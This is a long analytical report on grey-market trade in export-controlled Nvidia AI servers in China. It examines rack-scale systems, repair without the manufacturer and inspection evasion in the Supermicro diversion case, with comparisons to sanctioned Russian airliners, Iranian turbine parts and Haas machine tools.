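Servers also suit what many Chinese buyers want to do. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that China's large technology companies were particularly interested in B300 hardware for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. The eight GPUs in a B300 server have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters needs about one terabyte if each parameter takes one byte, so it fits in one server. An NVL72 can run the largest models more efficiently, but a company doesn't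 need one to run them.

Air-cooled servers are also easier to sell, because a dealer can demonstrate one in a warehouse with a strong enough power supply. Some vendors let buyers test a B200 server before taking it away, and DigiTimes reports that they also advertised after-sales support. Demonstrating an NVL72 rack would take a liquid-cooling system and more than 100 kilowatts. A rack buyer has to either buy it untested or visit a data centre where one is already running, so the seller's reputation matters much more.

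### Rack-scale systems in China

Despite this preference, one distributor told Wu and Olcott that it had sold ten GB200 racks for close to 40 million yuan each. The newspaper could not verify the claim, but it found several distributors advertising the racks on social media at consistent prices, for collection inside China. These advertisements are weak evidence, since several brokers can advertise the same rack, or one that none of them has seen. Many middlemen can be trying to trade very little stock, as when they crowded a Shenzhen hotel in 2026 looking for B300s.

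The claim, if true, is broadly consistent with a preference for servers. Ten racks would have brought in about $56 million, around a seventh of the server sales of Gate of the Era and its affiliates. They would also have been a tiny part of the whole trade. The research group Epoch AI counted allegations of diverted or missing chips equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. If each GPU in a GB200 rack is worth 2.5 H100s, ten racks are equivalent to 1,800 H100s, or 0.6% of that total.

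The GB300 rack in Shanghai is much better evidence, because it has a serial number. Shuoyao pledged the rack to Shanghai Innovation Bank for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million), according to Stan. The loan was 2.4 times the price quoted for a GB200 rack in July 2025, but the grey market had changed a great deal by the time of the loan. Nine B300 servers at the October 2026 price of 17 million yuan each would have cost 153 million yuan. The bank may also have had other security for the loan.

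Bloomberg's reporters found the serial number in loan documents and traced it to GIGABYTE through a public warranty database. This shows that the rack exists and that the borrower presented it as an asset in Shanghai, but not how well it works or who installed it. A lender could value a rack as collateral for its resale price even if it had never run a job.

A second company, Kezhan, described a "GB200 server" at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. It also listed 32 servers with H200 chips. A "GB200 server" could mean a whole NVL72, a single tray or a smaller machine that uses the same chips, so this may not be a second rack. Either way, the site had far more of the simpler H200 servers.

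In October 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300 chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Four eight-GPU servers hold that many chips, so the discovery is not evidence of a rack, though it is sometimes grouped with these cases. It does suggest that someone had connected restricted hardware to a working network. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, and Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket".

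No public report has yet identified a Vera Rubin rack in China, but the generation is new, so this is weak evidence about whether one could be installed there. The GB300 rack left GIGABYTE in late 2025 and became publicly known only about a year later.

### Delay and substitution

A delay would use up more of the equipment's useful life for an AI buyer than it did for Technopromexport. Losing one year wastes 4% of a turbine's life if it runs for 25 years, but a quarter of a GPU's if it is worth running for four. If complexity delayed the installation of racks by about a year, it could therefore be a serious barrier, even though it was a modest one for turbines.

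A delay of a few months would be much easier to bear. In April 2026, a month's rent for a B300 server in China was at most about 2.7% of its price. If a rack rents for the same share of its price, and installing it without the maker takes three extra months, the buyer loses rent worth about 8% of the purchase price. Grey-market buyers were already paying a premium many times larger than that. An installation that never works properly would cost far more, and buyers avoid that risk by choosing servers.

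Some Chinese companies have avoided the installation problem by using racks that stay abroad. 3DTested describes a start-up that gained access to 32 GB200 racks in Indonesia, which the telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison had bought from Aivres. Lawyers said the arrangement was legal. The racks held 2,304 GPUs, more than three times as many as the ten racks that the distributor claimed to have sold in China. The American restrictions on remote use in November 2026 make this option less attractive and may push some customers back towards diverted hardware.

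For now, complexity appears to move buyers towards simpler products much more than it stops them from buying. The Shanghai case suggests that racks can still get in, but most of the documented trade is in boards and eight-GPU servers. Buyers of these give up the rack's fast links but still get GPUs of the same generation.

This substitution works only while Nvidia sells its newest chips in a simple form. If it sold them only in full racks, barred buyers would have to learn to install racks, settle for older chips or rent. But Nvidia's Rubin generation also includes an eight-GPU system.

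## Repair and spare parts outside the manufacturer's network

A buyer who avoids racks and gets an eight-GPU server running still has to keep it running when parts fail. Nvidia claims that barred buyers can't do this at a reasonable cost. Service covers four things an owner depends on, and the owner can lose one and keep the others.

| What the owner needs | Who else can supply it | How soon its loss stops the equipment |
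|---|---|---|
| Spare parts | Distributors, brokers, or similar machines that the owner can strip | When a vital part fails and nobody has a spare |
| Skilled labour | Independent repair shops or the owner's own staff | At the first serious fault that they can't fix |
| Software and unlock codes | Usually only the maker, sometimes through a distributor | On a set date if the machine has a time lock; otherwise perhaps never |
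| Safety certification | A national regulator | At once for an airliner; never for a server |

Grey-market servicing is harder for aircraft than for AI hardware, at least where safety is concerned. A server can run without a safety certificate, and a GPU that fails during a job does not put passengers at risk.

### Russia's Western airliners after four years

In February 2022 Russia had 1,290 civilian aircraft in use, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. About 70% were foreign-made, and these carried 95% of the country's air traffic. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments banned the supply of aircraft, spare parts and maintenance. Leasing companies impounded 77 of the jets they had leased to Russian airlines, and Russia re-registered the rest as its own.

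The case is a very large test of the service claim, because hundreds of these complex aircraft lost their manufacturers' support almost at once. It is not evidence about smuggling whole machines, since the airlines had obtained the aircraft legally.

Some forecasters expected Russian airlines' Airbus and Boeing jets to stop flying within two to three months. Alexander Lanetsky, an aviation consultant in Lithuania, now attributes those forecasts to "an incorrect assessment of the situation", according to UNITED24 Media's *India Tied to Supply Chains Sending Sanctioned Aircraft Parts to Russia*. The airlines were operating 544 of these jets in early 2022 and 467 a year later, according to Bloomberg's *Russian airlines continue operating Western-made fleet by moving components from old aircrafts* (Philip, 2023). UNITED24 Media gives a figure of 460 for May 2026.

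The Russian airline fleet shrank by 77 in the first year, the same as the number of jets that leasing companies impounded. The match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that repossession reduced the fleet more that year than missing parts did. The fleet then shrank by only seven over the next three years, if the counts are comparable. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet with no motive to flatter Russian airlines, reports that they are offering 122 million seats this year, as many as in 2021.

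An airline can count an aircraft as part of its active fleet while it sits in a hangar. In June 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant counted the aircraft that were not flying at the 11 largest airlines, and Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) gives its figures:

| Airlines | Aircraft | Not flying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroflot group | 349 | 37 | 11% |
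| Pobeda (part of the Aeroflot group) | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| Other large airlines | 322 | 93 | 29% |
| S7 (one of the others) | 104 | 33 | 32% |

Of 673 aircraft, 130 (19%) were out of service. Experts regard about 10%, or 67 aircraft, as normal, so the excess was about 63. Kommersant's experts called this "not a bad result" for an industry that had been under sanctions for so long, but they expected it to get worse as the aircraft aged.

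Long-haul jets have been harder to keep flying. UNITED24 Media's *Sanctions Ground Over a Third of Russia's Long-Haul Passenger Planes* reports that fewer than 60 of Russia's 93 foreign-made wide-body aircraft work. Wide-body aircraft make up only about 16% of the global fleet, so their engines and parts are scarcer and more expensive.

In October 2026, Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* reported that Russia had also proposed to lease Vietnamese aircraft together with their crews and maintenance. The jets would be Airbuses or Boeings, so Vietnamese airlines would risk American or European sanctions if they agreed.

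### Spare parts from brokers and dismantled aircraft

A Ural Airlines A320 stopped flying on 14 November 2022. Three days later a navigation part made by the American company Northrop Grumman arrived for it, with a declared value of more than $250,000, and a week after that the jet was carrying passengers again. Reuters reconstructed these events from customs records and flight data, and its account is reproduced in Aviación al Día's *How Russia keeps its Western aircraft fleet operational* (2023). The airline had imported more than 20 of these devices since Russia invaded Ukraine.

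Estimates of the whole trade differ. Reuters found that at least $1.2 billion worth of parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found at least €1 billion worth over the longer period from February 2022 to September 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Has Imported 1Bln Euros in Sanctioned Aircraft Parts Since 2022* (2025). Yle looked at parts for Airbus and Boeing jets and said the true figure could be higher, so the two analyses probably counted different things. Either total is large enough to explain why the fleet kept flying. Yle identified 360 companies in the trade, with the biggest exporters in the United Arab Emirates, Gabon, China and Turkey.

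Later figures suggest the supply has continued. China alone exported at least $961 million worth of aviation parts to Russia between March 2022 and February 2026, four times as much as in the four years before the invasion, UNITED24 Media reports. A smaller route runs through India. Investigate Europe's *Boeing and Airbus shipments passed on to Russia via India, despite sanctions* tracks more than 700 cargoes, worth over $50 million, from Western companies to India and then to Russia.

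The prosecution of Oleg Patsulya and Vasilii Besedin shows how one of these supply lines worked. From May 2022, the two men took orders from Russian airlines and looked for the parts in the United States, including a carbon disc brake system for the Boeing 737. They lied to American suppliers about where the brakes were going, both in conversation and on export forms, according to FEDagent's *Sending Aircraft Parts to Russia Lands Two Men to Federal Prison*.

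Besedin bought through a company in Florida, while Patsulya dealt with the airlines for a Turkish company. In August 2022 Besedin found a supplier in Arizona with seven sets of brakes at $70,000 each, and Patsulya offered them to the Russian airline Smartavia for $103,000 each, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. The 47% markup is close to the 50% premium on B200 servers in China in July 2025, though the similarity doesn't prove much.

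Federal agents intercepted several of the brake shipments. By then Patsulya's company had received more than $4.5 million from Russian airlines. Both men were arrested in May 2023 and admitted knowing that the parts needed a licence (U.S. Department of Justice, *Russian Nationals Admit to Illegally Sending Controlled Aviation Technology to Russia*). Patsulya was sentenced to 70 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *Leader of Export Control Evasion Scheme Sentenced to 70 Months in Prison*). Three years after the arrests, all 42 of Pobeda's 737s were flying, so Russian airlines had evidently found other sources of brakes.

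Iran has obtained gas turbine parts in much the same way. Mahin Mojtahedzadeh ran ETCO-FZC, a Dubai company that supplied spare turbine parts to power companies in the Middle East. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Export Company Executive Pleads Guilty to Violating U.S. Sanctions Against Iran*, she admitted that from 2013 to 2017 she worked with companies in Canada and Germany, which bought more than $3 million worth of parts from two distributors in Saratoga County, New York. When the parts reached Canada and Germany, she and those companies arranged to send them on to ETCO's customers in Iran, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

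A second case involved Energy Republic, an export company in Cologne whose customers were mostly in Iran. Its technical managing director, Biria, admitted conspiring in 2017 with Olaf Tepper and others to buy about $1 million of turbine parts, also from a company in Saratoga County. Biria's sentence included a $5,000 fine, according to Iran Watch's *German Citizen Sentenced for Violating U.S. Sanctions Against Iran*.

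In these two cases, the buyers went to distributors, which had legitimate stock and many customers. A box of turbine parts is also far easier to ship than a 200-tonne turbine. The cases are better evidence of who sold the parts than of how well the turbines ran, because neither prosecution had to establish whether a power station in Iran would have stopped without the parts.

An owner who can't buy a part can take it from another machine. Charter 97 (2025), a Belarusian opposition site, reports a claim by Ukraine's foreign intelligence service that Aeroflot agreed to take eight Boeings from the cargo airline Volga-Dnepr to use for spare parts, at a price of about $130 million. Ukraine is at war with Russia, so the service may exaggerate Russia's shortage of parts. If the account is right, the aircraft cost about $16 million each. That price makes sense, even for aircraft that may never fly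 again, if a few parts from each can return several others to service.

### Repairs that need special skills

Spare parts are not enough if nobody can repair the machine, and jet engines show this most clearly. S7's main problem is the Pratt & Whitney engines on its A320neo and A321neo jets. The manufacturer found a rare defect in the metal of certain engine parts, which meant removing engines early and inspecting them. By January 2025, S7 had grounded 31 of its 39 jets of these types, according to The Moscow Times' *Half of Russia's Airbus A320neo Fleet Grounded Amid Engine Problems, Sanctions* (2025).

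The number of active A320neo-family jets in Russia has fallen by about three quarters, UNITED24 Media reports, and this is the only part of the foreign fleet to have shrunk sharply. The fall is due partly to a defect in the engines and partly to sanctions. Unlike airlines elsewhere, Russian airlines can't legally send an engine to an authorised workshop.

*Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (The Moscow Times, 2026) reports that airlines with many newer Western jets have struggled most with maintenance. Pobeda's older Boeing 737s do not have the same problem. AI hardware may follow this pattern. Eight-GPU servers are simpler and more common than racks, so independent workshops will probably learn to repair them first.

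Operators can send a broken part to skilled workers instead of bringing the workers to the machine. Russian airlines now have landing gear repaired in Iran, although attempts to repair engines there have made limited progress. In an older case, KanRus Trading, a Kansas company, sold Western aircraft electronics to Russian customers and repaired equipment used in Russian-made aircraft (UPI, 2023). Russia's security service, the FSB, received repaired equipment that KanRus had exported, according to court documents cited in AVweb's *Avionics Executive Sentenced In Russia Export Case*.

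KanRus was an authorised distributor of BendixKing instruments, according to WTTL's *Honeywell Dealer Indicted for Avionics Exports*, so its owner, Cyril Buyanovsky, and its vice president, Douglas Robertson, were part of a manufacturer's approved network. Prosecutors said that from 2020 they hid who the real users were and sent goods through Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Cyprus, Laos and Armenia. Oleg Chistyakov, a Latvian broker, admitted working with them, often through his own company in the Emirates, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Latvian Broker Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Illegally Export U.S. Aircraft Technology*.

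All three pleaded guilty. Robertson received 32 months in prison and Chistyakov 28, while Buyanovsky was still awaiting sentencing in June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Kansas business executive and Latvian broker sentenced to prison*. Buyanovsky also agreed to forfeit more than $450,000 worth of equipment.

### Unlock codes for Haas machine tools

Software can give a maker much more control than parts or labour do. Haas Automation, a Californian company, makes computer-controlled machine tools and sells some of them on instalments. If a payment is overdue, the machine shuts itself down. Once the customer has paid in full, Haas supplies a code of four to six characters that, when entered, lets the machine run indefinitely. The US Treasury office that enforces sanctions described this system when it settled with Haas (OFAC, 2025).

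Between December 2019 and March 2022, Haas's Russian distributor, Abamet, obtained seven of these codes for machines that belonged to five Russian companies under American sanctions. It got five from a Haas web portal and two from Haas staff. The last code dates from 22 March 2022, 19 days after Haas left the Russian market and ended Abamet's contract.

The Haas case supports the service claim better than any other older case. OFAC found that the machines would eventually have shut down without the codes, and a broker in Turkey or China would have had no stock of them to sell. Haas could have stopped the machines, but it didn't find out who owned the companies using them. The lock was meant to make customers pay, so it no longer worked as a control once they had paid.

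Spare parts reached barred users through the same network. BIS's *Order Relating to Haas Automation, Inc* lists 41 sales of parts between 2019 and 2024 to eight organisations on the Entity List, six in China and two in Russia. The parts included gearboxes and battery kits and were worth $29,254 in total, or about $714 per sale. Haas checked customers against the government's lists when it first exported a machine to them, but it didn't always check again when they needed parts. Haas made two of the sales after learning that BIS was looking into its compliance procedures.

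Most of these machines were not diverted. Nearly all had gone to customers in China and Russia before the United States put those customers on the list, although Haas had sent one to a Beijing university in 2011 without the licence it needed. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* states that the parts in its case were for machines that Haas had exported legally. The cases are evidence about service to barred users, however those users got their machines.

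Haas admitted the 41 violations and another involving inaccurate export filings, according to BIS's *Haas Automation to Pay Over $2.5 Million in Combined Civil Penalties* (2025). It made no admission in the OFAC settlement, which also covered one complete machine and 13 orders of parts. The two agencies valued the transactions at no more than about $127,000 in total, so the penalties were at least 20 times that amount.

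Nvidia's servers have no comparable payment lock, and they don't stop because their owner has missed an update.

### Safety certificates for Russian aircraft

Boeing and Airbus no longer vouch for Russian repairs, but Russia's regulator still issues the certificates that allow the aircraft to fly. In late 2025 it listed 1,088 of 1,135 commercial aircraft as airworthy, or 96%. This is consistent with Kommersant's count, because an airworthy aircraft may not be flying.

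The certificates are only as reliable as the maintenance records behind them. In February 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Russian Civil Aviation Faces Major Crisis as Nearly Half Aircraft Suspended* reported that the regulator said it had suspended more than 480 aircraft at some point between 2023 and 2025. Vladimir Kovalsky, an official at the regulator, complained that some operators claimed to have done work they hadn't. He described their attitude as "Yes, we falsified, but it doesn't affect safety."

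The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe counted more than 800 equipment malfunctions on Russian airliners that led to cancellations or emergency landings between January and late November 2025, up from just over 200 in the same period of 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025). The data came from a channel that monitors aviation incidents, so some of the increase could reflect better monitoring. JBizNews' *Russia's Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions*, a weaker source, cites estimates that incidents are rising by about 25% a year.

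The deadliest Russian crash of 2025 is poor evidence about Western parts, because the aircraft was a Soviet-designed An-24 built in 1976 and investigators thought crew error was the most likely cause. *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline* (Roslyakov, 2026) cites industry insiders who said that Russia had so far avoided a safety crisis but that its fleet would keep shrinking.

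Poor certification also lowers an aircraft's value. Russia's industry minister, Anton Alikhanov, said the government would press Boeing and Airbus to recognise repairs that Russian companies had made without the manufacturers' verification, which suggests that a Russian certificate is worth less than the manufacturers' own. A grey-market server loses less value from poor certification because a buyer can test it before paying.

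### Chip repair in Shenzhen

Nvidia can't legally repair or replace its restricted products in China, but about a dozen small companies there can. Reuters interviewed the owners of two such companies in Shenzhen in July 2025. BNN Bloomberg carries the full article, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025).

One of the two companies had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and started repairing AI chips in late 2024. Demand was so strong that its owners set up a separate company, which now repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month. The new company has a room that can hold 256 servers, where staff recreate a customer's data centre to check that repaired chips work. The other company switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025 and can handle up to 200 chips a month.

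| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs per month | Up to 500 | Up to 200 |
| Price per GPU | 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,400–2,800) | About 10% of the GPU's original price |

Both mostly repair H100s, along with A100s and other chips. The work includes testing software, fixing fans, finding faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. Some of the replacement parts presumably come from other broken GPUs, since the repair shops GamersNexus filmed in China salvaged chips from dead boards.

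Together the two companies have the capacity to repair 8,400 chips a year, according to their owners' figures. Nobody has published how many repairs succeed or how long the repaired chips last. Repair volume is not a reliable measure of smuggling, because Nvidia sold the A100 legally in China for about two years before the ban.

Nvidia responded that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The technical claim is wrong as a general statement. Reuters' sources said some of the H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years, which had raised the failure rate. They said a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair.

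### A 1,000-GPU cluster after three years without repair

Large training runs give another estimate of how often GPUs fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, it used up to 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. It attributed 148 of these to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. That makes 220 failures, or 1.34% of the GPUs in 54 days. Over a full year, the rate is:

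*220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1%*

Suppose a barred buyer has 1,000 GPUs in 125 servers and can replace ordinary parts such as fans and power supplies. If 9% of the working GPUs fail each year and nobody repairs them, 910 still work after one year, 828 after two and 754 after three.

The 9% rate could be too high or too low. Some of Meta's interruptions may have needed only a restart, which would make the rate of permanent failure lower. But Meta measured it over less than two months, on fairly new hardware in well-run data centres, and older chips may fail more often. The estimate from Reuters' sources is vaguer, so the table shows three readings of it along with Meta's rate. The last column shows the increase in hardware cost per working GPU-hour over a cluster in which every GPU works for all three years.

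| Assumption | GPUs working after three years | Average over the three years | Extra cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs fail at ages spread evenly from two to five years | 667 | 944 | 6% |
| 9% fail each year (Meta) | 754 | 871 | 15% |
| Constant failure rate, average life of five years | 549 | 752 | 33% |
| Constant failure rate, average life of two years | 223 | 518 | 93% |

The first row has fewer survivors than the second but a lower extra cost, because all of its failures come in the third year. The first row is also the most natural reading of "two to five years". The last row is very pessimistic, since it uses the bottom of the range as the average.

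The number of complete servers also depends on how the failures are spread. If GPUs fail at random at Meta's rate and none are moved between servers, the chance that all eight in a server survive three years is 0.754 to the eighth power, or about 10%, so only 13 of the 125 servers would still be complete. But the GPUs on an eight-GPU board are separate modules, so a skilled technician can move good ones from damaged servers into others. The 754 surviving GPUs would then fill 94 servers. This is the same remedy as stripping a Boeing for parts, and it works better for a buyer with many identical machines.

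Repair would improve the result further. If workshops can fix half of the failed GPUs, 868 would be working after three years. The buyer would pay for about 264 repairs, which would cost up to 5.3 million yuan at the first company's prices. The cluster would have cost 375 million yuan at 3 million yuan per server, the July 2025 price of the cheaper B200 servers, so repairs would add up to 1.4%. Repairing a B200 may well cost more than repairing an H100, but even at the second company's rate of 10% of the original GPU price, the repairs would cost only as much as about 26 new GPUs.

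### Whether poor service makes diverted chips a bad investment

A legal buyer would lose fewer GPUs because Nvidia usually replaces those that fail under warranty. A barred buyer may also miss updates to drivers and firmware, the software built into the hardware. Anyone can download many of Nvidia's drivers, but firmware often comes through the server's maker or a support contract. A server would normally keep working without the latest version, but it might lack bug fixes, security patches or speed improvements.

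Nobody has published a measurement of how much output each GPU loses to missing updates and longer interruptions, so suppose the loss is 10%. Meta reported that its training run was doing useful work more than 90% of the time, even with an interruption every three hours. Under the 10% assumption, at Meta's failure rate and with no repairs, the cluster would produce 78% of what a fully supported one would over three years, and each unit of computing would cost 28% more.

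In July 2025 the buyer was also paying a 50% premium for the hardware. Together, the premium and the lack of service make a unit of computing from a diverted server nearly twice as expensive as it is for a legal American buyer (1.5 ÷ 0.78 = 1.92), excluding electricity. The premium accounts for more of the difference than the lack of service does.

A barred buyer can't get the American price, so it is more useful to compare with what the server could earn. At the April 2026 rent of up to 190,000 yuan a month, a B300 server would earn up to 6.84 million yuan over three years. The losses above would reduce that to 5.36 million, before electricity and other running costs.

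| Date of purchase | Price of a B300 server | Three years' rent with full service | Three years' rent without service or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | 6.84 million yuan | 5.36 million yuan |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | 6.84 million yuan | 5.36 million yuan |
| October 2026 | 17 million yuan | 6.84 million yuan | 5.36 million yuan |

A buyer in late 2025 would earn back the purchase price even with no service. At the same rent, a buyer in October 2026 would lose heavily over three years even with Nvidia's full support. On these assumptions, poor service turns a profit into a loss only if the purchase price is between 5.36 and 6.84 million yuan. Nvidia's economic argument was therefore right for some buyers and wrong for others, depending mostly on what they paid.

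The servers may also hold their value for longer than three years. Chinese buyers were still paying high prices for A100 servers in 2026, although Nvidia couldn't legally service them there. Buyers must have expected them to keep running for a while.

The service claim is more plausible for someone who owns a single NVL72. If its GPUs also fail at 9% a year, about six of its 18 compute trays will contain at least one failed GPU after a year without repair, and about 12 will after three years. The rack can still run smaller jobs, but the large linked group of GPUs that made it worth buying keeps shrinking. In the GB200 version, two GPUs share a board with a processor, so replacing one is harder than moving a module between eight-GPU servers. The owner also has no second rack to take trays from, whereas an owner of ten racks could strip one to keep the other nine running.

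## Whether inspectors can find large equipment that has been moved

If diverted machines can run for years without their makers' help, inspectors also have years to find them. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's heaviest systems are "fairly easy to keep track of". That could mean that somebody will notice them being moved, that an inspector can confirm they are at their declared site, or that the authorities can recover them from somewhere else. A machine's size may help with one of these tasks but not the others. Journalists found the Siemens turbines in Crimea, for example, but Siemens never got them back.

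### Recognising a turbine and a server by sight

In the summer of 2017 Reuters journalists recognised turbines under tarpaulins in a Crimean port. A tarpaulin hides a turbine's nameplate but not its size or the outline of its casing. The location also made the turbines easier to identify, because Russia was building two gas power stations in Crimea, press reports had already linked Siemens's turbines to those stations, and very few other objects of about 200 tonnes were likely to be there. Only a handful of companies make gas turbines this large, so identifying the type narrowed the possible sellers to a short list.

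An eight-GPU server looks like thousands of other metal boxes with fans, sockets and drive bays. Someone looking at the closed chassis can't tell which GPUs it contains, or whether it contains any. Lenovo lists the same weight for its model with H100 or H200 GPUs. Two servers of the same model differ on the outside only in their serial numbers.

A technician who knows the NVL72 rack would recognise its trays and coolant pipes at once, but only from inside the data hall. An observer on the street or using satellite images can see a data centre's substation and cooling equipment, which give some idea of how much power it uses but not of whose chips it runs. A crated rack looks like an ordinary tall box. Visual identification therefore works much better for turbines than for racks, even though both are too heavy to lift by hand.

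### Supermicro's servers and their replicas

The most detailed evidence about inspections of AI hardware comes from the prosecution of three men connected with Supermicro. Wally Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Steven Chang ran its Taiwan office (he is not the Nvidia manager surnamed Chang in the Keelung case). Willy Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations of March 2026. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian firm ("Company-1") order servers as if for the firm's own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Company-1 bought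 about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

At the American price of about $326,000 per B200 server, $510 million would buy about 1,560 servers. Boxed, they would weigh around 240 tonnes, which is heavier than one of the Crimean turbines. When prosecutors announced the charges, they did not mention any carrier or customs officer who had noticed the shipments.

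The size of Company-1's orders attracted attention, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. Sales to Company-1 brought Supermicro nearly $100 million in the quarter that ended in June 2024. The rapid growth led Supermicro to audit Company-1 and pause shipments that October. Supermicro's compliance staff paused shipments again in April 2025, soon lifted the hold, and ordered another review that summer.

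In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas in a rented warehouse, and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. One auditor allegedly wasn't at the warehouse but was enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for while Sun sent him photos and videos of the replicas, the Californian television station KION reported.

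The audit was therefore a weak test of whether a careful inspector can tell a replica from a real server. A replica has to look right, but it can't run. If every server in the warehouse was a replica, switching on any one of them would have exposed the scheme. Even a mixture would have been risky. If 5% of the servers were replicas and an auditor tested 50 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one would be:

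*1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%*

An auditor could also have asked why the servers were in a warehouse. At $326,000 each, 2,107 servers would cost about $690 million, and their GPUs would lose value quickly while they sat unused. New data centres are often late, so a buyer may have an honest reason to store hardware. But a buyer who keeps servers in storage also doesn't have to show them running. Running all 2,107 at the maximum power of Nvidia's own B200 model would take 30 megawatts, more than any ordinary warehouse has.

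Several days after the August audit, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. The hold was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment the following March. In December 2025 the bureau arranged its own inspection. On 18 December, just before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on some of the replicas from the August audit. They then put the replicas back in Supermicro's boxes. Prosecutors allege that Sun then answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

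Serial number stickers can be moved from one server to another, so an inspector can't verify a server just by comparing its sticker with a sales list. The inspector has to switch the server on to check the hardware itself.

A replica server rack would be much easier to build and move than a replica of a 200-tonne turbine. Even if a convincing replica rack cost $50,000, that would be less than 1% of the $5.6 million grey-market price of a real NVL72. A running rack is harder to fake, because a real one needs coolant and draws more than 100 kilowatts. The rack's size therefore helps an inspector much more at a working data centre than at a warehouse.

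### What Sun admitted and what remains alleged

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts. They were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). A court filing made the plea public the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to 12 November.

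In his plea, Sun admitted part of what he was accused of in March, that he conspired with others to send servers to China without a licence. The obstruction count was not among the original charges and probably concerns the December inspection, although other conduct could support it. His plea to these four counts doesn't prove that Liaw, Chang or anyone else was guilty, and it doesn't establish the $2.5 billion total.

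On 8 December 2026 the government unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. It adds a fourth man, the Chinese executive Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and names the Singapore firm Megaspeed.

| Person | Role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Willy Sun | Outside broker | Pleaded guilty to four counts; sentencing set for 8 September 2027 |
| Wally Liaw | Supermicro co-founder | Pleaded not guilty; due in court on 3 May 2027 |
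| Steven Chang | Former head of Supermicro's Taiwan office | Charged; fugitive |
| Shuwei Shao | Owner of several Chinese companies | Charged; fugitive |

Prosecutors allege that Shao arranged the shipments and ordered the servers through his own companies, which concealed the real buyers. These were Megaspeed and several Chinese customers, some with ties to the Chinese military, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

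Supermicro's compliance team put a hold on Megaspeed in about late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the indictment and press reports. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't buy directly because it would fail Supermicro's checks. Liaw is accused of then asking Sun to place Shao's order, for over 1,000 servers, through a firm in Japan, and of texting that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July 2025 he allegedly wrote to Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?"

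If the messages are genuine and mean what they appear to mean, Supermicro's compliance check worked only in that it rejected Megaspeed, and a senior executive then bypassed it. A jury has not yet heard Liaw's answer. Sun's agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him after Liaw's court date, so he has a strong reason to help them. The messages and camera recordings will therefore matter more than his testimony alone.

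Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro. The company says the men broke its policies and deceived it, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company had received a second subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. It imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records cited in a summary of Bloomberg's reporting on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to a Bloomberg passage in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

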